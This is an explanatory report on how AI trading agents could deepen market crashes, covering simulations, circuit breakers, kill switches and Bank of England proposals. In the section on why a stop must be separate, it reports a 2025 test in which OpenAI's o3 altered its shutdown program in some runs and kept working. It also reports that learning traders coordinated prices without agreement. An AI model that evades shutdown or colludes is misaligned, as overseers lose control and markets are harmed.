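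Kohli measured the drop in the stock index that the agents' own trades caused in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. This tail loss was 0.62 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent at a 5 percent share and 2.16 percent at a 15 percent share. The fivefold rise from 1 to 5 percent made the loss 2.3 times as large, close to the square root of five, largely because Kohli assumed a square-root price impact. With linear impact and a risk rule for every agent, the loss rose from 3.1 percent at a 5 percent share to 10.5 percent at a 20 percent share.

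The speed of the agents also mattered. The AI agents caused tail losses 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client only once a month. The danger hardly showed in ordinary statistics such as the index's annual volatility, which was 19.7 percent even when agents managed 15 percent of the market, compared with 19.5 percent without them.

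One might expect the losses to grow if most clients used the same provider. Kohli measures how independent the agents' views are with this formula:

effective number of investors = 1 ÷ ((1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H))

Here h is the share of the variation in views that is personal to each client, which Kohli sets at 0.4. ρ is the share of the rest that all providers' models have in common. Kohli sets it at 0.48, based on an experiment in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). H, the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares, measures concentration. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5 percent of chatbot use, and H was 0.66. The formula then gives 1 ÷ (0.6 × 0.82), or about 2, so millions of clients have views about as varied as those of two independent investors. Even a very large number of providers of equal size would raise the figure only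 to 3.5.

Relying on a single provider did not increase the tail loss. When agents held strong views and managed 5 percent of the market, the loss was 1.44 percent with a single provider and 2.05 percent with fully independent views. An agent that dislikes one stock usually sells it to buy another, so shared views mostly move money between stocks. The risk rules drove the market-wide falls because they make agents sell all their stocks at once.

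Concentration did matter when one provider's model went wrong. An error affecting 80 percent of agents lowered the index by 1.05 percent, but the same error at one of ten equal providers lowered it by only 0.19 percent.

Kohli tested each possible remedy on the same simulated histories and clients, with agents managing 5 percent of the market:

| Change | Effect on tail loss (%) |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0 |
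| More personal advice | +3 to +6 |
| Random variation added to agents' views | 0 to +12 |
| Trades spread over 5 days | −24 |
| Trades spread over 10 days | −36 |
| Risk settings varied between clients | −43 to −52 |
| Cap on agents' trading when their total is high | −27 to −59 |
| Five-day trades, varied risk settings and a cap | −63 |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients, and it cut the loss by 59 to 70 percent under 14 other sets of assumptions. The cap limited trading on only 0.7 percent of days, compared with 14.6 percent when Kohli used it alone.

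The best single remedy depended on the selling rule. Varying the settings cut losses by 65 percent when every agent followed a volatility target, because they were all responding to much the same volatility. It had little effect on rules triggered by a client's losses, because clients with different portfolios already reach the trigger at different times. Spreading trades over five days worked better for those rules, cutting losses by 34 percent.

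Kohli also replayed past market falls with agents managing 10 percent of the market. In the 2020 crash, a fall of about 40 percent, the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. They did not deepen the final low in 2008 or 2022. In those slower declines, they sold early and had begun to buy back before the bottom. The combined remedy reduced the extra fall in 2020 to 2.5 points, with a margin of error of 2.6 points.

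### An index of fragility

A supervisor cannot see every client's risk settings, so Kohli proposes an index that needs only totals and public prices:

fragility index = 10,000 × Y × daily volatility × √(typical net trade) ÷ (1 − κ)

Y scales the price impact and is 1 in Kohli's main model, and κ is the loop gain. The typical net trade is the standard deviation of the agents' combined daily purchases or sales, as a share of market volume. If daily volatility is 1 percent, the typical net trade is 4 percent of volume and κ is near zero, the index is about 10,000 × 0.01 × √0.04, or 20. The index doubles if volatility doubles or if the typical net trade becomes four times as large.

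Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies with randomly chosen features, using data from the first half of each economy's five years to predict the tail loss in the second half. Kohli fitted the relation on 160 economies and checked it on the other 80, where the index explained 56 percent of the variation in losses. The agents' share of the market explained 23 percent, the similarity of their views explained 12 percent, and provider concentration explained none.

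The average error was still 0.39 percentage points, compared with a median loss of 0.87. The index is therefore better at ranking markets by danger than at predicting the size of a loss. Kohli also derived the index from the same theory that shaped the simulated markets, so it may fit real markets less well.

To use the index, a supervisor would need the agents' combined trades from every platform. Because this is a sum, platforms could use encryption to add up their totals and publish only the result, with a little random noise to protect individual clients. In Kohli's simulation with ten million clients, a cap on trading worked as well with the noisy total as with the exact one.

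### Acting alike without imitating one another

Ross and colleagues tested whether more capable models trade more independently. They gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of each model's orders that responded to the gap between price and true value, and compared what was left for each pair of models. More capable pairs, as measured by general tests unrelated to finance, behaved more alike. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference.

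Such similarity limits how much a larger population can help. If the leftover part of each agent's orders has variance σ², and the correlation between two agents is ρ, then for N agents

variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was about 0.010, so even an unlimited number of agents would remove only about half the variance.

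The evidence for the link with capability is weak. Each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. Ross and colleagues adjusted only for the gap between price and value, so if two good models reacted sensibly to the same rise in volatility, the method counted that as correlated behavior too.

Trading agents that act alike can help or harm a market. When Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of LLM agents rose. But when all the agents read the same misleading commentary, pricing errors in all-LLM markets were five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that the smallest model tested produced the most efficient prices in simulated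 auctions, which is another reason not to assume that better models make better markets.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) seems to contradict these warnings. Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment first run with 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the people with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. An asset was worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private hint, which was right 70 percent of the time, and could see earlier trades. Only one trader acted in each round, and a formula then updated the price.

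The AI agents followed their own hints in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. They almost never copied earlier traders, even when copying would have been profitable. Their explanations suggest that they often ignored the trading history. For example, if earlier purchases have raised the price to 80, that price implies an 80 percent chance that the asset is worth 100. A favorable hint should raise that chance to 0.8 × 0.7 ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 90 percent, so the trader should buy. An agent that looks only at its hint values the asset at 70, so it sells.

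The results changed with the instructions. In one version, the agents copied in 47 percent of decisions after Hansen and Lee told them when copying would be profitable. When red stood for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. Researchers testing a population of agents should therefore repeat their questions in different wordings before treating the answers as an agent's settled behavior.

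Hansen and Lee's result is compatible with Wang and Saxena's crashes, because agents that never copy one another can still sell together if they all react to the same signal. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, herding means ignoring one's own information to follow others. The agents avoided it because they trusted their own hints, which differed from trader to trader. In Wang and Saxena's market, every agent sees the same falling price, and many can sell before the value traders have absorbed the first orders.

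Two other conflicts also come from the design of the tests. Ross and colleagues gave their agents an estimate of the asset's true value, so the agents bought when the price fell below that estimate. Wang and Saxena's agents saw only prices, their own positions and sometimes news, and those that sold after the price fell pushed it down further.

Kohli found that using more providers did not reduce market-wide selling. But in Wang and Saxena's market, the larger fall deepened to 12.8 percent with a mix of all three models, compared with 17.3 percent with DeepSeek alone. Kohli's providers influence only an agent's opinions about stocks, and the same risk rules apply whichever provider a client uses. In Wang and Saxena's market, the model itself decides whether to sell after a fall, so adding Luna replaces some sellers with agents that hold.

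Variety among agents can also make a fall worse. When Wang and Saxena told Luna agents to act as five kinds of investor, one of which followed trends, the same 9.2 percent fall grew to 12.7 percent. An analyst should find out how the agents differ before counting diversity as protection.

### Agents that learn to use other traders' rules

The agents described so far respond to prices but do not try to influence them. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* studies agents that consider how today's trades will affect later prices. Its market contains a few well-informed speculators, trend-followers who buy after rises and sell after falls, and arbitrageurs with too little money to correct every wrong price. The speculators may together push the price away from the asset's value, wait for the trend-followers to push it further, and then take their profits.

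For example, speculators might sell short at an average of $99 and drive the price down to $97. If trend-followers then sell and the price drops to $90, the speculators can buy back at an average of $93 and gain $6 a share. Traders who sold ahead of the portfolio insurers in October 1987 made money in much the same way.

These speculators use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions repeatedly and comes to favor those that earned more. Goldstein (2026), in slides published by the European Central Bank, describes how such programs learned to coordinate price paths that benefited them. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes earlier simulations in which learning traders without this ability to plan also made higher profits than they would have under competition. They traded less aggressively against one another,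 without any communication or agreement, and this made the market less liquid. Traders that can plan could also trade more aggressively together.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) shows mathematically that learning agents can amplify trend-following in a market where a formula sets the price. It also derives a threshold at which market making collapses. This collapse has the same kind of hysteresis as the earlier example with two resting prices.

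These findings come from programs that learn by trading many times in the same market, so they don't show that an LLM agent would discover the strategy. But such programs could exploit an LLM agent that follows trends by selling after prices fall, as DeepSeek did. Kohli's model leaves out traders who anticipate the agents' sales, and the value traders in Wang and Saxena's market respond only to the current price. Both simulations could therefore understate the danger of a predictable agent.

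| Study | Agents | What they respond to | Effect of adding them or acting alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Recorded answers of three LLMs | Recent prices, own losses, news | Deeper falls if the model sells on losses |
| Kohli | Programmed rules | Views, volatility, clients' losses | Larger tail losses from shared risk rules |
| Ross and colleagues | LLMs deciding live | Estimate of true value, prices, commentary | Better prices, unless shared information is wrong |
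| Hansen and Lee | LLMs deciding live, one at a time | Private hints, earlier trades | Less copying than among professionals |
| Goldstein | Programs that learn by trial and error | Effect of their own trades on later prices | Coordinated moves at others' expense |

### What simulations leave open

Simulations can show whether a mechanism is possible and which control interrupts it, but not how likely it is in a real market. The likelihood depends on how much money AI agents manage, what their owners have told them to do and how many of the agents use the same settings. Kohli had to try a range of values for the agents' market share because large-scale data on their trades do not yet exist.

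The assumptions about buyers matter just as much. Unlike many potential buyers in October 1987, Wang and Saxena's value traders are given the asset's true value and never run out of money, so the price recovers once the selling stops. With half as many value traders, the larger program lowered the simulated price by 18.4 percent without agents and by 31.6 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents. Comparisons between runs with and without a control are more reliable than the size of any single fall, because both runs share the same assumptions about buyers.

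Test results also go out of date. The LLMs in these experiments were smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, and two models in the same test could respond to a loss in opposite ways. A firm would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or its instructions.

The BIS launched *Project Logos* (2026) on 4 June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will put LLM agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. It will track how the agents divide money between investments and respond to constraints over time, whereas Wang and Saxena tested single orders. According to a BIS project poster, the researchers will also look for the causes of correlated behavior, examine whether it amplifies stress and test ways to change it.

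The partners plan to produce a working prototype and a report, but they appear to have published no results by early December 2026. A common test bed would let central banks run different models under the same conditions, which would help settle the conflicts that come from experimental design. The banks would still need real agents' order records to check whether the simulated agents behave like those already trading.

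## Halting a cascade with circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker is a preset rule that pauses trading or limits price moves when a price or index crosses a threshold. A kill switch stops the orders of a single firm or agent without needing the cooperation of the system that sends them. Both interrupt a feedback loop after it has started. Sellers may still want to sell when a halt ends, so the halt helps only if something changes while it lasts.

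### One market under separate rules

In January 1988, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms recommended circuit breakers and four other measures: a single agency to coordinate rules across markets, unified clearing, consistent margins, and better information about trading in related markets. It reasoned that stocks, index futures and options were in economic terms one market, because the same investors, trading strategies and lenders linked them. But the SEC regulated stocks and options, the CFTC regulated futures, and each exchange decided for itself when to halt trading. A halt on one exchange could therefore send sellers to another, or leave traders there without a hedge.

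The Task Force expected coordinated halts to give firms time to settle their debts and buyers time to respond to published order imbalances. Halts would also remind investors that a market can absorb only so much selling at once, which might discourage them from using strategies that depend on selling more.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St*, traders generally thought the Task Force's proposals too radical, and President Reagan praised the analysis without endorsing the recommendations. Congress never created the single agency, a role the Task Force had suggested giving to the Federal Reserve. But in October 1988 the stock and futures exchanges adopted coordinated halts, which stopped trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400.

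### The halts of 20 October 1987

The exchanges had no common rule for halting trading on the Tuesday after the crash, and one halt led to another. The Chicago Board Options Exchange stopped trading at 11:45 because its own rule required most of the stocks in its index to be trading in New York. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended S&P 500 futures at 12:15, after many stocks had stopped trading and a rumor had spread that the New York Stock Exchange was about to close, though it stayed open.

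Supporters of halts credit the suspension with the Dow's brief rise while the futures were shut. Critics reply that the halt only postponed the insurers' orders, and that it left specialists and options dealers unable to hedge with S&P 500 futures. The Wall Street Journal reported a month later that a smaller index future at the Chicago Board of Trade had kept trading during the halt and had risen steeply at about 12:30. The Dow's rise is weak evidence for either side because so much happened within an hour, including the share buybacks.

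Hong Kong halted trading for much longer, closing its stock exchange on 20 October for the rest of the week. When it reopened on Monday 26 October, the Hang Seng index fell 33 percent in a day. Part of that drop reflected falls in other markets while Hong Kong was shut. But the closure had not brought in enough buyers, and investors who had lost money on index futures owed so much that the futures market needed a HK$2 billion rescue.

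### Setting the terms of a halt

The American market-wide levels of 7, 13 and 20 percent have applied since 2013, and the SEC made them permanent in 2022. The table compares them with the limits on single American stocks and the rule China introduced in January 2016.

| | American market-wide halt | American single-stock limit | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | S&P 500 against the previous close | Stock price against its average over about five minutes | CSI 300 index against the previous close |
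| Threshold | Falls of 7, 13 and 20% | Usually 5% up or down for large stocks, 10% for others | 5 and 7%, up or down |
| Scope | Stocks, options and index futures | One stock | Stocks and index futures |
| Length | 15 minutes at 7 or 13%, if before 3:25 p.m.; rest of the day at 20% | Five minutes, if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds | 15 minutes at 5%; rest of the day at 7% |

The measure that triggers a halt has to reflect current prices. On the morning of 19 October 1987, a halt based on the published index would have been delayed, because the index still used old prices for stocks that had not yet opened. A comparison with the previous close also misses a decline spread over several days. The Dow lost about 10 percent between 14 and 16 October, but no single day's loss reached 7 percent.

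A threshold set in points can become outdated as the index rises. When the exchanges chose a threshold of 250 points in 1988, that was nearly 12 percent of the Dow. They later raised it to 350 points, but the Dow rose faster, and by 27 October 1997 a 350-point fall was only 4.5 percent. Trading stopped that afternoon at 2:36 and resumed at 3:06. Within half an hour the Dow's total fall had reached 550 points, or 7.1 percent, and the market closed for the day. The Dow regained more than half the loss the next day. The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds in 1998.

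The threshold also has to suit the selling rules in the market. In the earlier example with two resting prices, automated selling starts at a 5 percent fall and has a loop gain of 2 until the fall reaches 10 percent. If bad news alone would lower prices by 4 percent, the unstable price is 6 percent down. Suppose a large order pushes the market past that point and a halt stops it at 7 percent down. If nothing changes during the halt, the news still accounts for 4 points and automated selling for another 4. Their total of 8 exceeds the current fall of 7, so the price keeps falling until it is 14 percent down.

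Suppose that 5 percent of the uninformed investors learn during the halt that the sellers are following a rule. By the earlier calculation, the loop gain drops to 0.9. The news and automated selling now account for a fall of only 4 + 0.9 × 2, or 5.8 percent, which is less than 7 percent, so the price rises when trading resumes and settles 4 percent down. The halt can come after the price has passed the unstable level, as long as it gives enough buyers time to learn who is selling.

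A halt that covers too few markets can disrupt the trading that keeps related prices in line. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused individual stocks and exchange-traded funds 1,278 times. These funds hold baskets of stocks, and arbitrageurs keep each fund's price close to the value of its basket. With some of the stocks paused and prices uncertain, many arbitrageurs held back. Some broad index funds briefly fell more than 20 percent, while the S&P 500 was down only about 5 percent at its low that morning.

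The right length for a trading halt depends on what needs to happen before trading resumes. Five minutes may be enough to correct a mistaken order, but a pension scheme may need days to move cash. Debts to lenders and clearinghouses can keep growing during the halt. A long halt also makes a portfolio insurer's next order bigger, just as a missed sale does.

Trading often restarts with an auction, in which the exchange collects orders and finds the one price at which the most shares can trade. If the exchange publishes the imbalance between buy and sell orders beforehand, buyers can see how many of the shares for sale still lack buyers. In 1988, the Task Force suggested considering something similar, making the specialists' order books public when orders were badly unbalanced.

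The rule should also state who may override it. On 19 October 1987, the SEC chairman's reported remark about a possible trading halt gave traders a reason to sell before anyone had decided to impose one. A fixed threshold removes that uncertainty, but sellers then know in advance when the market will close.

### Do halts bring in buyers or hurry sellers?

Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein, the economists who had worked on the Task Force's staff, set out the theoretical case for halts in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (1991). They argued that buyers hold back when they can't tell what price they will pay. Suppose a buyer thinks a stock is worth $80 and sees a last price of $75. An order that goes through at once should gain $5 a share. If a backlog delays it for an hour, the price might be $65 or $85 by then. If those prices are equally likely, the average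 gain is still $5, but the buyer now has an even chance of losing $5 a share.

A cautious buyer orders fewer shares or waits, so demand shrinks just as the selling peaks. A buyer who thinks a stock is worth $80 can avoid overpaying by setting a maximum price of $75, but that order is most likely to go through after worse news, when the stock may no longer be worth $80. A halt lets the exchange clear the backlog of orders and reopen at a single price that everyone can see. This argument fits October 1987 well, when some orders took over an hour to go through. It is weaker for a modern market where orders go through almost at once, although buyers may still need time to work out why prices are falling.

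*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed how the prospect of a halt can make a fall worse. Suppose a fund plans to sell in an hour. Selling now would cost it an extra 0.5 percent in price impact, but getting stuck in a halt would cost it 5 percent. The fund should sell now if it thinks the chance of a halt is above 0.5 ÷ 5, or 10 percent. Its sale moves the price closer to the threshold and raises the chance of a halt for the next fund, so the circuit breaker can itself trigger selling. Economists call this the magnet effect.

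*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result using a model in which optimistic investors borrow to buy stock from pessimistic ones. The optimists can't reduce their positions while the market is shut, so they have to do it beforehand, and the pessimists increasingly set the price as the threshold approaches. The model's circuit breaker narrows the range of prices over a day, but makes prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it.

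Market-wide halts are rare, so much of the evidence comes from daily price limits on single stocks. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) used high-frequency data from Taiwan, where stocks could then move no more than 7 percent a day. Prices clearly accelerated toward the upper limit but only slightly toward the lower one. This gives modest support to the fear that people rush to sell when a halt is near.

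### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China's circuit breaker rule lasted four trading days. On Monday 4 January 2016, the CSI 300 had fallen 5 percent by 1:12 p.m., and trading stopped for 15 minutes. About six minutes after it resumed, the index was down 7 percent and the market closed. On Thursday 7 January, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., and the index hit 7 percent within about two minutes of reopening. The securities regulator suspended the rule that evening and said it had shown a magnet effect.

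The two thresholds were too close together for such a volatile market. The gap between the first halt and closure was only 2 percentage points, while the CSI 300 typically moved about 2.5 percent a day in 2015. An investor who saw trading resume with the index down 5 percent had good reason to expect the market to close, and so to sell at once.

But the currency was also weakening that week, and investors expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to end on 8 January. Stocks rose on Friday, when trading resumed without the rule, but by the end of January the CSI 300 was about 10 percent below its level when the rule ended. The speed of the final falls is good evidence that investors rushed to sell before the market closed, but the rule probably did not cause most of the month's decline.

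The American rule faced a harder test in March 2020, when fear of the coronavirus pandemic set off the 7 percent halt four times.

| Date | Time of halt | Change in S&P 500 at the close (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6 |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5 |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0 |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2 |

The market never reached the 13 percent threshold. A working group of exchanges and other firms reported in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed trading, and it recommended keeping the thresholds. The exchanges were reviewing their own rule, so their approval is weaker evidence than an outside study would be. Three of the halts came within five minutes of the opening, after prices had fallen overnight, which left almost no time for a rush toward the threshold. Only the 18 March halt reasonably tests the magnet effect within the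 trading day, and one case is not enough to rule it out.

These episodes suggest that wider gaps between thresholds are safer, though China and the United States differed in many other ways. The episodes don't show that halts make the final fall smaller. After each of South Korea's market-wide halts in 2026, the leveraged funds still had to rebalance at the next close.

### Stopping one firm's orders

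A market-wide halt is a crude way to deal with a fault at a single firm. Brokers can check each order before it reaches the exchange and reject it if it is too large, too far from the current price or a likely duplicate. They can also cap a client's position or daily losses. If those controls fail, a kill switch cancels unfilled orders and blocks new ones. In the United States, an SEC rule in force since 2011 requires brokers to have automatic checks under their own control. Since 2018, European Union rules have required algorithmic trading firms to have a kill switch.

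Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, shows what can happen without a kill switch. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician failed to install new software on one of the eight servers that sent out customers' orders. The new software reused a setting that had once turned on an old trading program. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the server without the new software started the old program, which kept sending orders because it could no longer count the shares it had already traded.

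In about 45 minutes the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and had sold short $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, prices moved more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

The account that held these positions had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, so an automatic check would have triggered in about a second. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, and the old program started running there too.

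A kill switch would have kept the position small, but it could not have sold the shares Knight already held. A firm therefore also needs a plan for any position it still holds after the switch is used. Selling everything at once may start another cascade, as it did in the simulated market where agents followed stop-loss orders.

### Why the stop has to be separate

If a stop command has to pass through the faulty system, the fault may block it. Even a working system may respond too slowly. An AI agent that makes a decision every four minutes, and checks for the command only then, would take two minutes on average to stop and four at worst, whereas a broker's gateway can block the next order immediately.

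A large language model adds a further risk because it interprets an instruction to stop as it does any other text, and may not follow it. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of simple tasks and told it to allow itself to be shut down partway through. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 altered the shutdown program and kept working. The tasks did not involve trading, and o3 is now an old model, but the test shows why an agent should not be able to edit the control that stops it.

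The switch should therefore run at a broker or exchange and use its own price data and position records. The agent should have no password that lets it change its limits or restore its access. The firm should practice using the switch, since Knight's staff had to improvise while the company was losing about $10 million a minute.

### When a stop removes buyers

Stopping every automated trader can also make a fall worse, because some of them are buying. When index arbitrage stopped in October 1987, the futures market lost buyers.

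An analyst can check for this danger with the loop gain, κ. Suppose that after a 1 percent fall, some AI agents sell 0.05 percent of the market, others buy 0.04 percent, and people following margin rules sell 0.06 percent, so net sales are 0.07 percent. If selling 0.1 percent of the market lowers the price by 0.5 percent, these sales lower it by a further 0.35 percent, and κ is 0.35. The table shows what happens to a 4 percent fall caused by news if a regulator switches off all the agents.

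| | Net sales after a 1% fall (% of market) | Price impact of selling 0.1% of the market (%) | κ | Total after a 4% fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents active | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 6.2 |
| Agents stopped, same liquidity | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 5.7 |
| Agents stopped, liquidity halved | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 10.0 |

Switching off the agents helps slightly if liquidity stays the same. If some of them were also market makers and their absence halves liquidity, the total fall in price is much larger. The regulator therefore needs to know which agents are selling before choosing this control. Halting all trading avoids the problem during the halt, but the problem may return when trading reopens if the automated buyers stay away.

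### What the Bank of England has proposed for AI agents

British officials have moved from watching for this problem to discussing specific controls. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, told members of Parliament that AI did not yet pose one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In March 2026, the committee expected the risks to rise, potentially rapidly, and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

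A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank disagreed and described its simulations of how agents might affect trading.

In *Agents of change* (June 2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She said the Bank could use simulations to explore whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a collapse, and whether an agent's goals could include public policy aims. She did not propose thresholds or say who would operate the controls.

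Breeden also doubted that a person could realistically approve everything agents do. Even if 400 agents each make only one decision every 240 seconds, they make 100 decisions a minute. A person who spends 30 seconds on each can review two a minute, so the firm would need 50 reviewers at all times. Those reviewers might also approve sales that look reasonable individually but are harmful together. People are better able to set an agent's limits beforehand and to decide whether it may restart.

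In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026). By November Hall was also more worried, warning that trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

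Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that, in its November assessment, the Financial Policy Committee still saw only limited use of agents in the most important financial functions, but wanted safeguards to increase as agents gained authority. The committee warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each agent worked as intended.

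A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave, shows roughly how much authority firms give agents. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80 percent used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46 percent let agents act within set restrictions, 22 percent gave them conditional autonomy and only 2 percent allowed broad autonomy. These figures count firms, not money, and cover all kinds of financial work, so they don't measure the share of trading that agents control.

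Some regulators and economists think existing rules are enough. The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on those it had. Haddock made a broader case against new regulation after the 1987 crash, arguing that a loss justifies it only if a regulator can do better than private firms and the benefit exceeds the cost. Exchanges already had reasons to improve their controls, and the SEC might already have had the powers it needed. Investors had also reacted without being told to, and by 1989 portfolio insurance had shrunk to about a quarter of its size before the crash.

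That argument is persuasive for shares on a large exchange, where halts apply regardless of who or what is selling and brokers must already check orders. It is less persuasive where agents move deposits between banks, because a stock exchange's circuit breaker cannot stop those transfers. A strategy's shrinking also comes too late to help investors who have already lost money.

A switch that stopped only AI agents would need a reliable way to tell which orders come from an agent, which existing halts do not need. The committee's assessment touches on this problem. According to Business Quarter, firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Without such records, a regulator could stop the agents that firms had declared while undeclared ones kept selling.

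## Making a cascade less likely before stress arrives

Circuit breakers and kill switches act once prices are falling. Other measures lower the loop gain, κ, or move the tipping point while markets are still calm. Each changes at least one of the three terms whose product is κ. Limits on adoption reduce the share of the market that follows the rule. Cash buffers and varied triggers reduce the amount sold for a given fall in price. Information and outside money reduce the price impact.

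### Announcing a sale in advance

Sunshine trading means announcing a large order before sending it to the market. *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility* (Grossman, 1987) describes how Kidder, Peabody did this for LOR, the portfolio insurance firm. The broker told other traders that after a fixed period it would bring large orders to the trading floor and auction them. By doing this, it gave buyers time to raise money and let them know that the seller was following a formula and had no bad news. Kidder could not announce everything, because full notice might have broken exchange rules against arranging trades beforehand.

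In Gennotte and Leland's model, a sale moves the price far less when other investors know that a rule caused it. But sellers fear that if they announce a sale, others will sell first and then buy back from them at a lower price. How well this works for those traders depends on what the seller announces. Suppose a fund announces that it will sell $100 million of stock at 2:00 whatever the price. A trader who sells at noon doesn't change the size of that order, and must compete with everyone else who has prepared to buy when buying back. Suppose instead that the fund holds $5 billion of stock and announces that it will sell 2 percent of it for each 1 percent fall in the price. A trader who pushes the price down 1 percent then makes the fund sell another $100 million.

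The Japanese government sold a fixed amount of telephone shares in 1988, and the sale barely moved the price. South Korea's leveraged funds instead published a trading rule, and traders sold ahead of them. Announcing an amount and a time is therefore safer than announcing a formula. A portfolio insurer can announce an amount and a time only after prices have fallen and its formula has produced an order, which leaves buyers little time.

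Admati and Pfleiderer (1991), in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*, found that announcing a trade in advance typically lowers trading costs for those who do it, but could help or hurt other traders. For example, sellers who don't announce may get worse prices if buyers start to suspect they have bad news.

### What the price of an option reveals

Grossman's main argument, made two months before the crash and published in final form in 1988, is that copying a put option hides information that buying one would reveal. In his example, a fund with $1,000 and a floor of $900 copies a put by holding 69 shares at $10 each and selling half of them if the price falls to $9. Nobody else can see that plan until the order arrives. If the fund bought a real put, its purchase would help raise the price of puts, and everyone could see how much protection investors wanted.

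Potential buyers need this information early because they have to keep money available and can't quickly get back what they have put into, say, mortgages. Suppose the market will need $20 billion from them if portfolio insurance is popular and nothing if it is not, and the two cases are equally likely. Buyers who can't tell which case they are in might set aside $10 billion. Half of the time that money would sit idle, and the other half the market would be $10 billion short. If they saw a high put price, they would know to set aside more, and the insurers' sales would then move prices less. The high price would also discourage some funds from insuring, so a smaller share of the market would be under the rule.

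Jacobs argued that real option-like contracts would also remove the selling, since the buyer doesn't need to trade as prices fall. That is true only if the seller of the contract can bear the loss. Otherwise the seller, often a bank, has to sell stock as prices fall. Traded options make the planned selling visible but may not reduce it. They are also expensive to provide. Grossman accepted that nobody could run a liquid market in every option investors might want, and that copying an option through trading saves that cost.

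He opposed forcing investors to publish their plans because exchanges could not tell a fund that follows a formula from one that has paid for research, and making the second fund reveal its plans would discourage research. He proposed a voluntary, anonymous system instead. An exchange's computer would collect stop-loss and other conditional orders and continuously publish the total to be bought or sold at each level of the index. Buyers would know about heavy selling before the index reached the level that would trigger it. The weakness is that a hostile trader could use the same totals to see how far the index had to fall before the selling started.

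Regulators can publish market-wide totals without revealing the thresholds at which firms would sell. According to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), hedge funds' net borrowing against British gilts had fallen about 40 percent from £100 billion by mid-April, then recovered to around £85 billion. The Bank publishes such figures so that firms can compare their own positions with the market's. Such a total shows how much money might have to leave the market at the same time, but not what would make it leave. Dealers may also resist greater openness. In Cespa and Vives's model, a more transparent market benefits the investors who need to trade, but dealers may lose.

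### Limiting how much sells, and how fast

The simplest limit is a ceiling on the share of the market that may follow a selling rule:

highest safe share = target κ ÷ (percentage sold per 1 percent fall × price impact)

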